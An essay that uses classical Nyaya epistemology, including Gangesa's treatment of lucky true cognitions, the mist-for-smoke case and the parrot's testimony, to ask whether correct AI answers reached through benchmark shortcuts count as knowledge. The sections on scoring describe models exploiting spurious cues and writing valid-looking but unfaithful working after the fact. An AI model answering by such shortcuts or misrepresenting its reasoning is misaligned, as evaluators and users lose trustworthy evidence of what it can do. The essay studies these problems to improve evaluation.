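# Does a correct AI answer reached by an invalid shortcut count as knowledge? The Nyaya distinction between true cognition and valid source, applied to evaluation

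## How right answers are scored, and the Nyaya terms for judging them

Nyaya is a classical Indian school of logic and epistemology whose philosophers disagreed about whether a person who reaches a truth by accident knows it. People who test AI systems face a similar case when a system gets the right answer through a shortcut that bypasses what the question was meant to require.

Suppose a test item asks how long a tank takes to empty if it holds 240 litres and drains at 16 litres a minute. The options are "12", "15 minutes", "18" and "24", because the test writer carelessly left the units off the wrong answers. One system divides 240 by 16 and picks "15 minutes". Another does no division and picks whichever option has a unit. Both get the mark, and if the same slip runs through all hundred items of the test, both score a hundred. The unit is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with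 the right answer in this test but not in general. If none of the options had units, the dividing system would still score a hundred, while the other would drop to about 25, the score that random picking gives.

Outcome scoring marks only the final answer, and it is the normal way to test language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 81.3% used exact matching against an answer key at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) grants that outcome scoring is simple and objective and lets evaluators compare models, but points out that it misses cases where a model reaches the right answer through memorisation, a spurious correlation, or a chain of errors that happen to cancel.

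Both systems correctly answered 15 minutes to the tank problem, so it is fair to give both the mark. This report calls that item credit. An ability claim goes further and infers from many marks what a system can do, such as solve word problems. Bean and colleagues describe the steps behind such a claim: researchers pick a phenomenon, set a task to represent it, score the task with a metric, and then draw a conclusion about the phenomenon. With GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for the conclusion. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence of it, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark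 results as if they were capabilities.

A score is stronger evidence of an ability when a system without that ability would be less likely to get the same score. A system that guesses at random among four options has a chance of 0.25^100, less than one in 10^60, of getting all hundred items right, so a perfect score more or less rules out guessing. It doesn't rule out the system that looks for units, because that system was also certain to get a perfect score. Adding another thousand items with the same slip would not rule it out either.

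Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sets out what is needed to infer ability from scores. Machine learning researchers already know the statistical conditions: enough items, a representative sample of them, and a test set independent of the system under test. Psychologists also expect scores on two separately built tests of the same task to agree, and a score that stands in for a real-world skill to predict that skill. Either check would expose the unit-spotting system. Freiesleben also wants researchers to write down beforehand how an ability should relate to other abilities (a "nomological network") and then see whether the scores fit.

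A stricter rival view, which Freiesleben takes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is much closer to asking how the answer was reached. Freiesleben rejects the view for language models, arguing that nobody can yet identify what inside a model would count as "reasoning". That objection has some force for a word as broad as "reasoning", but less for the tank, where "did it divide?" is a fairly definite question.

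### Scoring the steps

Process scoring marks a model's working as well as its answer. In one example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model should have reached 25,913 in an intermediate step but got 26,047. The next step took the smaller of two numbers, 88 × 26,047 − 96 and −69. The first is a large positive number whether the model uses 25,913 or 26,047, so the result was −69 and the final answer was right. Outcome scoring gave the solution 1, and process scoring gave it 0.6. Another model made its only mistake in the last computation and got 0 for the answer but 5/6 for the process. Some evaluators judge the answer and the process separately. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give one label to the final answer and another to the first false step.

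It is not clear how often scores for answers and scores for reasoning differ. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models correctly answered 117 of 146 olympiad problems, but human checks found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found such mismatches to be extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but common when models had to say which of two responses was better. The paper's explanation is that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. A random choice between two options is right half the time. The two mathematics results may differ because olympiad problems are hard, and because people checked the olympiad reasoning while a language model checked the MATH-500 solutions.

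The choice of grader may matter a good deal. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took mathematics solutions with valid answers and spoiled the reasoning by deleting a step, shuffling the steps, dropping a premise from the question, or substituting a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, each able to solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, then graded the results. The best model caught 83.4% of the spoiled solutions, and GPT 5 caught 51.6%. The 195 people in the study caught 74.5%, though on easier problems. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and passed the solution, which amounts to scoring the outcome.

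A more basic difficulty is that the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes valid reasoning, whose steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the information the model actually relied on. The unit-spotting system could pick its option and then write "240 ÷ 16 = 15" underneath, which is valid but unfaithful. One test is to alter the written step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. Nwadike and colleagues treat imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, not a reason to give up on process scoring.

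### Nyaya and its terms

The word "nyaya" means a rule or method of reasoning. The school's oldest surviving text, the *Nyaya-sutra*, is attributed to Gautama and dates from about 200 CE. Much of the later work was commentary on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya* entry places Vatsyayana around 450, Uddyotakara around 600, Vacaspati Misra around 900 and Udayana around 975. Gangesa began the "new" school around 1325. These philosophers thought that people must understand the world properly to obtain the goods it offers, including happiness, so they began with an account of how people find things out. They argued for centuries with Buddhists and others who rejected large parts of that account.

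Nyaya philosophers evaluate the cognition (*jnana*), a single conscious event of awareness that can be true or false. Seeing a fence outside the window is a cognition, and so is looking at a dark sky and concluding that it will rain. A belief that somebody still holds while asleep is not a cognition.

A *prama* is a cognition that is true and not merely remembered. Recollection is excluded because it only retrieves what an earlier cognition acquired. *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck* (Das 2021) reconstructs Gangesa's more exact definition. A cognition that attributes some feature x to some thing y by some relation R is a prama if and only if it is not a recollection and x stands in R to y. For example, when someone sees a banana as yellow, the cognition is a prama just in case that yellow is in that banana. The definition sets no condition on evidence, method or reliability.

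A *pramana* is a source or instrument that produces prama. Nyaya philosophers accept four: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. Their standard example of comparison is a person who has heard that a water buffalo looks something like a cow, later sees such an animal in the countryside, and recognises it as a water buffalo.

Translators usually write "knowledge" for prama, and sometimes for jnana too. Using it for jnana is plainly a mistake in philosophical texts, since a jnana can be false, and it gave English readers the phrase "false knowledge". Ganeri (2018), in *Epistemology from a Sanskritic Point of View*, thinks that "knowledge" is a poor fit even for prama, because the English word suggests a standing state and raises the question of whether its holder is entitled to it. On Ganeri's account, prama is a successful performance, like an archer's shot that hits the target,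 and has no separate condition of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, by contrast, treats the match with "knowledge" as nearly perfect. Both terms do require truth, which may be enough for the encyclopedia's purposes. But the difference between an event and a state is real, and treating prama as an event suits evaluation, where each judgment is about one answer on one occasion.

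The Nyaya concept of cognition is harder to apply to machines. Nyaya authors hold that a cognition is a conscious event and a quality of a self, which they take to be a non-material substance. On a strict reading, an AI system's output is a prama only if the system is aware, and a test score can't establish whether it is. Evaluators can still use the structure of the Nyaya terms to describe what an answer attributes to what, on what ground, and through what causes, without deciding whether the system is aware.

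### Smoke on the hill

In the standard Nyaya inference, a person sees smoke on a hill and infers that there is fire there. The hill is the site, the smoke is the reason, and the fire is the target. The first step is seeing that the site has the reason.

The person then recalls that wherever there is smoke there is fire. This exceptionless relation is called pervasion (*vyapti*), written in modern notation as ∀x(Smoke(x) → Fire(x)). It runs only from smoke to fire, so fire without smoke doesn't affect the inference, but smoke without fire would invalidate it. People learn the relation from places such as a kitchen hearth, which has both, and can check it against places such as a lake, which has neither.

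The next step is the combining judgement (*paramarsa*) that this hill has smoke, which fire pervades. The conclusion that there is fire on the hill follows only after this judgement. Uddyotakara added the step because inference happens in a mind, and a person can know that the hill is smoking and that smoke means fire without ever putting the two together. The step can still look redundant, and the Buddhist logician Dignaga, on whose work Uddyotakara drew, had managed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the inference to K(SpHa) → K(Sa), which means that if someone knows that the hill (a) has smoke (H) that fire pervades (Sp), that person comes to know that the hill has fire (Sa). The arrow means causation, not logical implication.

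Nyaya authors give little weight to the modern distinction between a valid argument and a sound one, because the point of inference is to produce knowledge. To them, an argument with perfect form but a false premise is defective. They sort defects by what is wrong with the reason, and call a reason with such a defect a pseudo-reason (*hetvabhasa*). The names below follow Das, and the examples adapt those of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

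| Pseudo-reason | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved | The site does not have the reason | "Your mother is in town, since her Prius is outside", when she owns no Prius |
| Deviating | The reason also occurs without the target | "My mother is visiting, since there is a Mazda outside", when plenty of other people drive Mazdas |
| Incompatible | The reason points to the opposite of the target | "Jones was unkind, since he gave his life for others" |
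| Rebutted | A better source has already shown that the target is absent | "My friend is out of town, since he does not answer his phone", when the speaker has just seen him in a café |
| Counterbalanced | An equally strong reason supports the opposite conclusion | "Order in living things proves that God exists", against "pointless suffering proves that God does not" |

The shortcut in the tank example fits this scheme fairly well. The site is the option "15 minutes", the reason is that it has a unit, and the target is being the right answer. Every option with a unit in the hundred items is right, but elsewhere wrong options often have units too, which makes this a deviating reason.

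### Two claims that pull apart

Nyaya authors define prama by truth. Many of them also hold that every prama comes from causes that could not have produced an error, a thesis Das calls Nyaya Infallibilism. On this view, a source that is right 99 times in 100 is not a pramana, because a pramana never yields a false cognition. When someone mistakes a rope for a snake, Nyaya authors say that what occurred only resembled perception, not that perception failed. Udayana even says that being a pramana consists in not erring.

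The two claims usually agree, but they conflict when a cognition is true by accident. Suppose someone mistakes mist on a hill for smoke and concludes that there is fire on the hill, and a fire happens to be burning there. The conclusion is true and not remembered, so by the definition it is a prama. But it came from a mistake that could just as well have led to a falsehood, so by the thesis about sources it is not a prama. On Das's reading, the early authors did not count such cognitions as prama, while Gangesa and his successors did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a common Indian view that a lucky guess is not knowledge, which fits the early authors much better than Gangesa.

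Western philosophers took up similar cases after Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Das notes two differences. Their subject is knowledge, which can be a standing state, whereas a prama is always an event. They also mostly wanted a condition that would rule out luck, which the later Nyaya authors were not looking for.

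## Mist taken for smoke: a true conclusion from a false premise

Someone looks at a hill in the early morning, mistakes mist for smoke, and infers in the usual way that there is fire on the hill. There is a fire on the hill, but it has nothing to do with the mist.

The rule about smoke and fire is true, and the person applies it properly. The observation and the combining judgement that relies on it are false, but the conclusion is true.

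Indian philosophers outside Nyaya knew similar examples. Prasastapada, a sixth-century author of the allied Vaisesika school, listed mist presented as smoke among the defective reasons. Ganeri recounts a version by the Buddhist Dharmottara in which someone mistakes black dust for a swarm of flies and infers that rotting meat is nearby, which is true.

### Why the early authors rejected the inference

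A good reason has to be present in the site, and there is no smoke on this hill, so the smoke is a pseudo-reason of the unproved kind. Early Nyaya authors held that reasoning from a pseudo-reason only resembles inference.

A sceptic argued that inference proves nothing, citing cases where it goes wrong. Someone sees a full river and infers that it has rained, but a dam has raised the water. Someone sees ants carrying their eggs and infers that it will rain, but something has wrecked their nest. Someone hears what sounds like a peacock's cry and infers that a peacock is there, but a person made the noise. Vatsyayana replied that the fault lay with the people and not with inference, because they had relied on things that lacked the distinguishing characteristics of a real sign. The peacock example has the same defect as the mist, since the supposed reason, a peacock's cry, was never there.

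The sceptic complained about false conclusions, but the conclusion about the hill is true. Das argues that if reasoning from a defective reason isn't inference, it can't produce inferential prama, even when the conclusion happens to be true. This goes beyond what Vatsyayana wrote, but it seems a fair extension. Kumarila, a seventh-century philosopher of the rival Mimamsa school, went further and argued that nobody can reach a true conclusion by such reasoning.

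Das also offers an explanation of the early view. In an inference, knowledge has to pass from the earlier steps to the conclusion, so seeing the smoke and grasping the rule must both be prama. The person looking at the mist does not know that there is smoke on the hill, so that knowledge cannot pass to the conclusion.

### Sources that never err

This verdict rests on the doctrine that a pramana never errs. Udayana's version follows from his definition of an instrument as the most effective cause of a result, one whose operation is immediately followed by that result. A pramana is the instrument of prama, and prama is true, so a true cognition follows whenever a pramana operates. If a false cognition follows, no pramana was operating. This is why he says that being a pramana consists in not erring.

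Dasti's *Parasitism and Disjunctivism in Nyāya Epistemology* (2012) collects similar statements from across the early school. The *Nyaya-sutra* includes inerrancy in its definition of perception. Uddyotakara wrote, "That which errs is not a pramana." Jayanta, a ninth-century author, argued that the inerrancy condition also applies to the other three sources.

Nyaya authors answer the objection that people often misperceive things by attributing such errors to pseudo-sources, which imitate the real ones, as when someone takes a rope for a snake. They admit that people often can't tell the difference at the time, but they still hold that seeing a snake and seeming to see one are different kinds of event, and that the difference isn't just luck.

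Jayanta and Udayana added that the causes of a prama must include an epistemic virtue (*guna*), a positive factor that makes the cognition true. Udayana argued that the absence of faults isn't enough. For an inference, the person must also correctly recognise that the site has the reason and that the target pervades it. The person who mistook mist for smoke doesn't meet this requirement.

### Sriharsa's objection

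The twelfth-century Vedanta philosopher Sriharsa used this case against Udayana. Udayana had defined prama as a true cognition that is not a recollection, and the conclusion about the fire fits that definition. But it has none of the virtues that Udayana said every inferential prama must have, so he could not consistently accept or reject it as prama.

Sriharsa himself thought it was not prama. Ganeri finds it unclear whether Sriharsa was reporting how Sanskrit speakers used the word or teaching them to use it more strictly.

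Adding the source to the definition, so that prama is a true cognition from a properly working source, doesn't solve the problem. Sriharsa asked what "properly working" means. The examples of lucky truth go wrong in very different ways, and the only general description of the fault is that the source failed to yield truth. The definition then becomes "a true cognition from a source that yields a true cognition", which adds nothing and still includes the mist, because the mist did lead to a true cognition. Ganeri compares this to defining clean water as water from a certain spring. Knowing the source of clean water is useful, but it doesn't explain why the water is clean.

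Another repair is to rule out false premises, but Sriharsa had a counterexample to that too. Someone who recognises cows by the dewlap, the fold of skin under the neck, correctly sees that a distant animal is a cow, but mistakes a piece of cloth hanging under its neck for the dewlap. The person perceived the cow and did not infer it, so there was no premise to rule out.

Sriharsa thought the whole attempt to define prama was a mistake. Sarkar, in *Placing Nyāya Epistemology Properly in the Western Tradition*, suggests that this objection is most serious when read as a point about causes. Nyaya authors claim that only their four sources produce prama. If a true cognition can arise by accident, without any of the four, the claim is false. They could not dismiss this by saying that they had never required justification.

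### Gangesa's replies

Gangesa accepted the definition of prama as true cognition, along with its consequences. By that definition, the conclusion is prama if the fire that the person attributes to the hill is really there, whether or not there is smoke. Anyone who wants to keep the definition but exclude this case has to show that the conclusion is false, and Gangesa considered two ways of doing so.

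One is to say that the person inferred a different fire from the one on the hill. The Nyaya account of error makes this more plausible than it sounds. On that account, a false cognition never invents anything, but puts something real in the wrong place. A person who takes mother-of-pearl for silver has seen silver before and attributes it to the shell. In the same way, the person who takes mist for smoke attributes to the hill some smoke from elsewhere, perhaps from a kitchen. If the inferred fire is the one that accompanies that smoke, it is a kitchen fire, which is not on the hill.

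Gangesa answered that there is no evidence for this. The person could walk up the hill, see the fire, and recognise it as the one inferred. Das finds this reply weak, because the opponent can deny that it is genuine recognition. A better answer, which Gangesa took from Sriharsa, uses an example in which the thing inferred is unique. Someone who infers from an animal's horns that it is a cow attributes cowhood to it. Nyaya authors believe that all cows share a single cowhood, so there is no second one that the person could have inferred by mistake.

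The opponent could instead suggest that the person thinks of the fire as whatever pervades the thing seen. No fire pervades mist, so the conclusion would still be false. Gangesa replied with the case of a person who mistakes light on the hill for smoke. There is again no smoke, so the reason is just as defective, but fire does pervade this light, so the conclusion is true even by the opponent's test. This doesn't settle the mist case, but it shows that a conclusion can be true by that test even when the reason is absent.

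The other way to make the conclusion false is to include the smoke in it. On this view, the person really concludes that "the hill that has smoke has fire", and no hill without smoke fits that description. This view has some merit, because the smoke appears in every earlier step of the inference, as the hill does, and nobody thinks that the conclusion leaves out the hill.

In Gangesa's first counterexample, somebody can't tell whether darkness is a positive thing or only the absence of light, and reasons that it is knowable either way. The conclusion is true, but the reasoning used both properties, and nothing has both. If the reason became part of the conclusion, the person would falsely conclude that darkness, which is both a positive thing and an absence, is knowable.

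The opponent might answer that the real reason was the single property of being one or the other. Gangesa replied that people can make this inference without ever having connected that property with being knowable. The opponent might say instead that the conclusion mentions only some property or other that being knowable pervades. But then the mist conclusion becomes "the hill, which has some property that fire pervades, has fire", which is also true.

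Finally, Gangesa granted the opponent's point and changed the example. The person still sees mist, but there happens to be smoke elsewhere on the same hill. "The hill that has smoke has fire" is then entirely true, even though the person reached it by mistaking mist for smoke. Including the smoke in the conclusion doesn't exclude luck, because the person can be lucky about the smoke too.

Das thinks this reply is decisive, but Rucidatta, one of Gangesa's commentators, did not. He argued that the conclusion can contain only what the combining judgement supplied, which was the mist mistaken for smoke. The real smoke elsewhere on the hill was not part of that judgement. If it had been, the judgement would have been correct too. This looks like a good objection, and on Rucidatta's analysis the conclusion about the fire could still be false. But as Das points out, his analysis doesn't help with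 the horned animal. The person in that case was right about the horns, so the conclusion is still true when it includes them. The definition therefore still admits some true conclusions drawn from bad reasons.

Later authors extended the point from false observations to false rules. Sarkar cites Raghunatha's example of someone who thinks that every substance has fire, notes that the hill is a substance, and concludes that the hill has fire. The rule is false, since water is a substance and has no fire, but Raghunatha still held that the inference can produce prama (true cognition). Sarkar explains that an inference requires the person to make certain judgements, but does not require them to be true.

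A modern experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers translated Gettier's cases and similar ones into Sanskrit and presented them to Visvabandhu Bhattacharyya, a traditional scholar with no training in Western philosophy. Each time, he said that if the cognition was true, it was prama. Ganeri cautions that Bhattacharyya had spent his life in Gangesa's tradition, which may have shaped his answers. They are probably better evidence of what the tradition teaches than of how people without that training understand the word.

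### What is wrong with a bad reason

If a bad reason can lead to prama, it is less obvious why a debater should object to one. Everyone agreed that pointing out a pseudo-reason was a good reply to an argument. The usual explanation was that such a reason doesn't prove the target (*asadhaka*, "non-probative").

Gangesa defines a non-probative reason as one that produces no cognition of the target in someone who is aware that it is non-probative. He rejected the more natural definition, a reason that never produces a correct cognition of the target in the site, because the mist did produce one. His own definition is a little awkward because it refers to itself, but his account of pseudo-reasons helps. A pseudo-reason has a defect that blocks the inference once the person notices it. Someone who learns that the smoke was mist can't rationally go on inferring fire from it. The definition leaves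 open what the person may have concluded before finding out, and whether that was true.

An evaluator who finds a fault in a system's reasoning is in a similar position. Suppose a system working on the tank problem misreads 240 litres as 24 and 16 litres a minute as 1.6, then divides correctly and gets 15 minutes. This closely resembles the mist case, since the rule is good, the observation is false, and the answer is true. When the evaluator finds the misreading, the answer is still right and the system keeps its mark. But the working no longer proves the answer, and anyone who wants a proof has to redo the calculation.

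The shortcut of picking the option with a unit relies instead on a deviating reason, and Gangesa's account applies to this kind too. Once the evaluator knows about the slip in the options, having a unit is no longer a reason to think "15 minutes" is right, though that answer is still right.

The evaluator has also been making an inference, in which the system is the site, its perfect score is the reason, and the ability to divide is the target. The shortcut shows that a perfect score can occur without the ability, so the score is a deviating reason and can't support the claim that the system can divide. The claim might still be true, since a system that looks for units may also be able to divide but not have needed to. In that case, an evaluator who inferred the ability from the score would have been right by luck, much like the person looking at the hill. To find out whether the system can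 divide, the evaluator could give every option a unit and run the test again.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because in Gangesa's account the reasoner notices the defect, and noticing it stops the inference. When an evaluator finds a shortcut, the finding usually doesn't reach the system, which goes on using the shortcut. The evaluator is more like the opponent in a debate.

There is some disagreement about whether a true conclusion still counts as knowledge when the person who reaches it is aware of a problem. Dasti (2013), in *Systematizing Nyāya*, reports a remark by Stephen Phillips, a translator of Gangesa, that Nyaya writers hold that awareness of a strong, unanswered counterargument reduces even a true inferential cognition to non-knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of knowledge that requires only that a cognition be true and not a recollection. The disagreement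 matters less when an evaluator finds the shortcut afterwards, because the AI has already answered.

### Are the sources really unerring?

Modern scholars disagree about the doctrine of unerring sources, specifically about whether "pramana" is factive, meaning that the term applies only where there is truth. Ganeri reviewed Phillips and N. S. Ramanuja Tatacharya's translation of Gangesa's chapter on perception and objected to their view of what a pramana is. Dasti and Phillips replied in *Pramāņa Are Factive* (2010), and Ganeri responded in *The study of indian epistemology* (2010).

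The factive reading rests on statements like Uddyotakara's, which are hard to take any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) extends it to Gangesa, for whom a genuine source never misleads and only pseudo-sources do. But perception and testimony obviously do mislead people, so some scholars have preferred to credit Nyaya authors with the more modest view that the sources are mostly reliable. In his later essay, Ganeri writes of sources that can "misfire" and still, with luck, lead to a truth. Sarkar says outright that the same pramana can produce a false cognition.

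Sarkar's argument depends on what the pramana (valid source) is in an inference. Later Nyaya authors identify it with the person's cognition of the rule, here that smoke always comes with fire. The person who saw mist had this true cognition, so in Sarkar's view they used a proper source. But they would have had the same cognition if there had been no fire on the hill, and would then have concluded something false. Either this source can err, or the source must include more than cognition of the rule, as the early statements about inerrancy seem to require.

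Phillips, as Dasti reports, sees a practical advantage in the factive reading. Anyone who explains knowledge by reliable processes has to specify which process they mean, and any one event is an instance of many. When the system picks "15 minutes", it is choosing the option with a unit, which works every time on this test, but it is also choosing an answer by its format, which probably works much less well in general. If a pramana is successful by definition, nobody has to decide which of these success rates counts. But a good track record then can't show whether a pramana was at work on a particular occasion.

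The dispute leaves open whether the conclusion that there is a fire, drawn from mist mistaken for smoke, counts as prama. According to the encyclopedia, prama must be produced in the right way as well as be true, which seems to exclude this conclusion. Das agrees that Gangesa kept a version of the doctrine of unerring causes, but argues that Gangesa found such causes even for lucky truths, so the conclusion still counts as prama.

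### Two grades of knowledge

Some scholars ease the conflict by distinguishing a weaker and a stronger kind of knowledge. Doctor (2016), in *Nyāya, J.L. Shaw and Epistemic Luck*, draws on a paper by the philosopher J. L. Shaw. On this account, Nyaya authors grant plain knowledge to people who reach a truth from faulty premises, but deny them the stronger kind. Doctor calls the stronger kind "reflective knowledge", a phrase from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard.

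Ganeri draws a similar distinction between fragile and robust success. Success is fragile if a small change in the situation would have made it a failure. The person looking at the hill succeeds, but would have been wrong if the fire had been on the next hill. Phillips, as Dasti describes him, also has two levels but draws the line between them in a different place.

| Reading | Weaker grade | Stronger grade | What the person who saw mist has |
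|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw, as Doctor presents him | Plain knowledge, which is compatible with luck | Reflective knowledge | The weaker grade |
| Ganeri on Gangesa | Fragile success | Robust success | The weaker grade |
| Phillips, as Dasti presents him | Unreflective knowledge from a working source | Certified knowledge, after checking the source | Apparently neither, since a working source never errs |

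On Phillips's reading, even the lower of Nyaya's two grades of knowledge needs a genuine source, and taking mist for smoke isn't one.

Ganeri's version is probably the most useful for evaluation. He holds that a fragile success is still a success, but that once someone has begun to doubt, only a robust one will resolve the doubt. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut is already in doubt, and can test directly for fragility by changing the options and checking whether the system still answers correctly.

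### Whether the source is the criterion

On Das's reading, the early authors held that whether a true cognition is prama depends on its source. For Gangesa, it depends only on whether the hill has fire. This became the standard view. Sylvan (2025), in *On the presentational unity of knowing in Nyāya*, quotes the definition from Annambhatta's seventeenth-century textbook, which requires only that the thing really have the attribute that the person takes it to have. Gangesa still thought that something must cause a cognition to be true, and he had to say what does so when the reason is bad, but the definition of prama doesn't depend on that explanation.

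The source matters again when someone wants to know whether a cognition is prama. As Sylvan explains, Nyaya philosophers hold that what makes a cognition prama lies outside it, so a person can't tell that it is prama just by having it. One way to check is to act on it. Someone who sees water, drinks it and is no longer thirsty can infer that the cognition was true. Another way is to work out whether it came from a genuine source. So for Gangesa, a genuine source is good evidence that a cognition is prama, but it isn't what makes the cognition prama.

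Evaluators with an answer key can skip this check when they give item credit, because they can use the key to see which answers are true. People who use the system afterwards usually have no key. If someone asks it how long a real tank will take to empty, and nobody has timed it, they may have little to judge the answer by except how the system reached it.

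## The parrot and the mistaken deceiver: true words from a speaker who does not know

A man wants to mislead a visitor. He thinks there is no pot in the next room, so he says, "There is a pot in the next room." The visitor has no reason to distrust him and believes it. But the man is wrong, and there is a pot in the room.

In another case, a parrot hidden behind a door strings words together at random and happens to say "There is a pot in the next room" in a voice like that of the hearer's friend. The hearer thinks the friend is speaking and believes the sentence, which is true.

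Gangesa mentions both cases briefly, and Das fills in the details. Each hearer gains a true cognition that isn't a recollection, from a speaker who doesn't know that there is a pot. Unlike the person who misread the evidence by taking mist for smoke, these hearers may have done nothing wrong, since the problem is with the speaker. People who believe a chatbot are often in a similar position, because they seldom see how it reached its answer.

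### The trustworthy speaker

The *Nyaya-sutra* defines testimony as the teaching of a trustworthy person. According to Vatsyayana, such a person must be directly acquainted with the matter, care about the listeners, and want to describe things as he or she found them. Das points out that the first condition, taken literally, seems to disqualify a palaeontologist from testifying about dinosaurs, even with good fossil evidence. Vacaspati Misra relaxed this condition, so that the speaker need only have settled the matter by a firm pramana, which could be inference.

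Even the relaxed version requires a speaker who knows the truth and wants to tell it. The deceiver and the parrot meet neither condition, so by the early standard neither sentence is a pramana and neither hearer gains prama. Early Nyaya writers thought of testimony as passing on what the speaker already knows, and neither of these speakers knows that the sentence is true.

The early Nyaya philosophers asked much less of the hearer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hearer needs no positive evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, only an absence of doubt. *Our Epistemic Dependence On Others* (2024) contrasts this with the view of Buddhist philosophers, who treated testimony as a kind of inference and expected more of the hearer. Oddly, on the early Nyaya view, two visitors could hear the same true sentence from two equally convincing hosts, and only one of them would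 learn anything, because only one host had looked in the room.

### One virtue for each source

Gangesa agreed with Udayana that every prama has an epistemic virtue among its causes. But he denied that a single virtue could serve for all of them, and gave each source its own.

In perception, the virtue is contact between the sense organ and many parts of the object, which lets the person make out its specific features. In inference it is a true combining judgement, and in comparison a true awareness of the similarity. In testimony it is the speaker's true awareness of what the sentence says. Gangesa's evidence is that each virtue is present when its kind of prama occurs and absent when it doesn't.

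In the lucky cases, a prama occurs without the virtue that was supposed to cause it. Both hearers have prama by Gangesa's definition, which requires only truth and novelty. But the parrot is not aware of any pot, and the deceiver believes there isn't one.

Gangesa developed the problem in a debate with Mimamsa, the school of Vedic interpretation. Its philosophers held that the Veda has no author, so its truth can't depend on an author's virtues. They thought that a sentence is a pramana as long as it has no defect behind it, such as a wish to deceive. Gangesa's counterexample was the mistaken deceiver, whose sentence has an obvious defect behind it but is still a pramana because it agrees with the facts. He added a slip of the tongue, in which someone who means to say "There is a pot" says "There is a cloth", and there is a cloth. Conversely, a false sentence from a parrot or a small child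 has none of the usual defects behind it, yet it isn't a pramana.

The Mimamsa opponent then used the example against Gangesa, asking what virtue produced the deceiver's sentence if it was a pramana. The same opponent also rejected the reply that a parrot's hearer thinks only "this creature says that there is a pot". The hearer has understood the words and has no reason to resist them, so he comes to believe that there is a pot in the ordinary way.

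### God as the missing speaker

One answer, which Gangesa credits to "those who know the tradition", is that God supplies the virtue. Nyaya authors believed that God is an agent in everything that happens, including the parrot's utterance, and God knows that there is a pot in the room. So the hearer's cognition does come from a speaker with true awareness of the fact stated. The same answer applies to the mist case, where the person's own combining judgement was false. God knows that the hill has something that fire pervades, and God's awareness takes the place of the false judgement.

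An opponent objected that this would make false testimony impossible, since God would be the source of false sentences too. Gangesa replied that God has no false cognitions, so God's awareness never includes the content of a false sentence, and such a sentence lacks the virtue.

Jayadeva Misra, who wrote a commentary on Gangesa in the fifteenth century, explained that tracing every true sentence back to God's knowledge keeps testimony uniform. The deceiver has to think of the pot in order to lie about it, and his thought happens to be true, but he is only supposing it. If a lucky supposition counted as a virtue, a sentence could be a pramana either because the speaker knew something or because the speaker supposed something that turned out to be true. Jayadeva thought these had too little in common to be one source, so Nyaya would have to add a fifth source to its four.

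Das reasonably finds the solution ad hoc, since God comes into the story only because nobody else in it knows about the pot. Ghosh, in *Tatparya and its role in verbal understanding*, discusses a similar move by later Nyaya philosophers to explain the speaker's intention (*tatparya*). Because a parrot has no intention of its own, they attributed its true sentences to God's intention and its false ones to its trainer's. Ghosh objects that God, as a cause of everything, can't be the special cause of understanding a particular sentence. On Ghosh's view, any intention belongs to whoever taught the parrot to speak, and its true sentences match the facts by coincidence.

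Ghosh's objection also applies to the appeal to God's awareness. God is aware of every truth, however people come to believe it, so this awareness can't explain how the hearer came to believe this one.

### Gangesa's own answer

Gangesa preferred to drop the requirement on the speaker. In ordinary speech, he says, the virtue is that the sentence has fitness (*yogyata*), its words depend on one another grammatically, and the speaker utters them close together. Alternatively, the virtue is the hearer's true awareness of these conditions.

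A sentence is fit if no prama rules it out. The stock example of an unfit sentence is "He sprinkles it with fire", since nobody can sprinkle with fire. The condition also excludes every other false sentence, because God at least knows that it is false, and that knowledge rules it out. No prama can rule out a true sentence, because every prama is true. So "There is a pot in the next room" is fit whenever there is a pot in the next room, no matter who or what says it.

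Someone could argue that the speaker still matters because fitness should be tested on what the speaker has in mind. The deceiver falsely believes that there is no pot, so his sentence would be unfit. The Mimamsa opponent had already answered this. The deceiver's mistake about the room does not directly cause his sentence. He says it because he wants the visitor to believe there is a pot. It is also simpler to define fitness by what the sentence says.

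Gangesa also argues that the speaker's knowledge has no causal role. Suppose a farmer tells a farmhand, "Bring the cow." The farmer speaks because she thinks these words will make the farmhand understand what to do. Her earlier awareness of what the sentence says is unnecessary, since the same words could come from whatever causes each of them separately, as they do in a parrot. This argument isn't very convincing in the farmer's case, since she would presumably have said something else if the cow had already been in the yard. But Gangesa needs a virtue that is present in every case of testimonial prama, and the parrot is enough to show that the speaker's knowledge is not always present, provided the parrot's hearer does have prama.

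Das calls this view localism because only the last factors before the cognition matter: the sentence and the hearer. Earlier events, in the speaker's mind or in the parrot's training, don't affect whether the hearer has prama.

The Sanskrit word "hari" can refer to the god Vishnu or to a lion. In a case that Das adapts from the commentator Mathuranatha, a believer tells an atheist friend that Hari exists, meaning the god, and the friend takes this to mean that lions exist. The friend's cognition is true, and Gangesa is willing to call it prama even though it rests on a misunderstanding. He adds that the sentence is not a pramana for what the believer meant.

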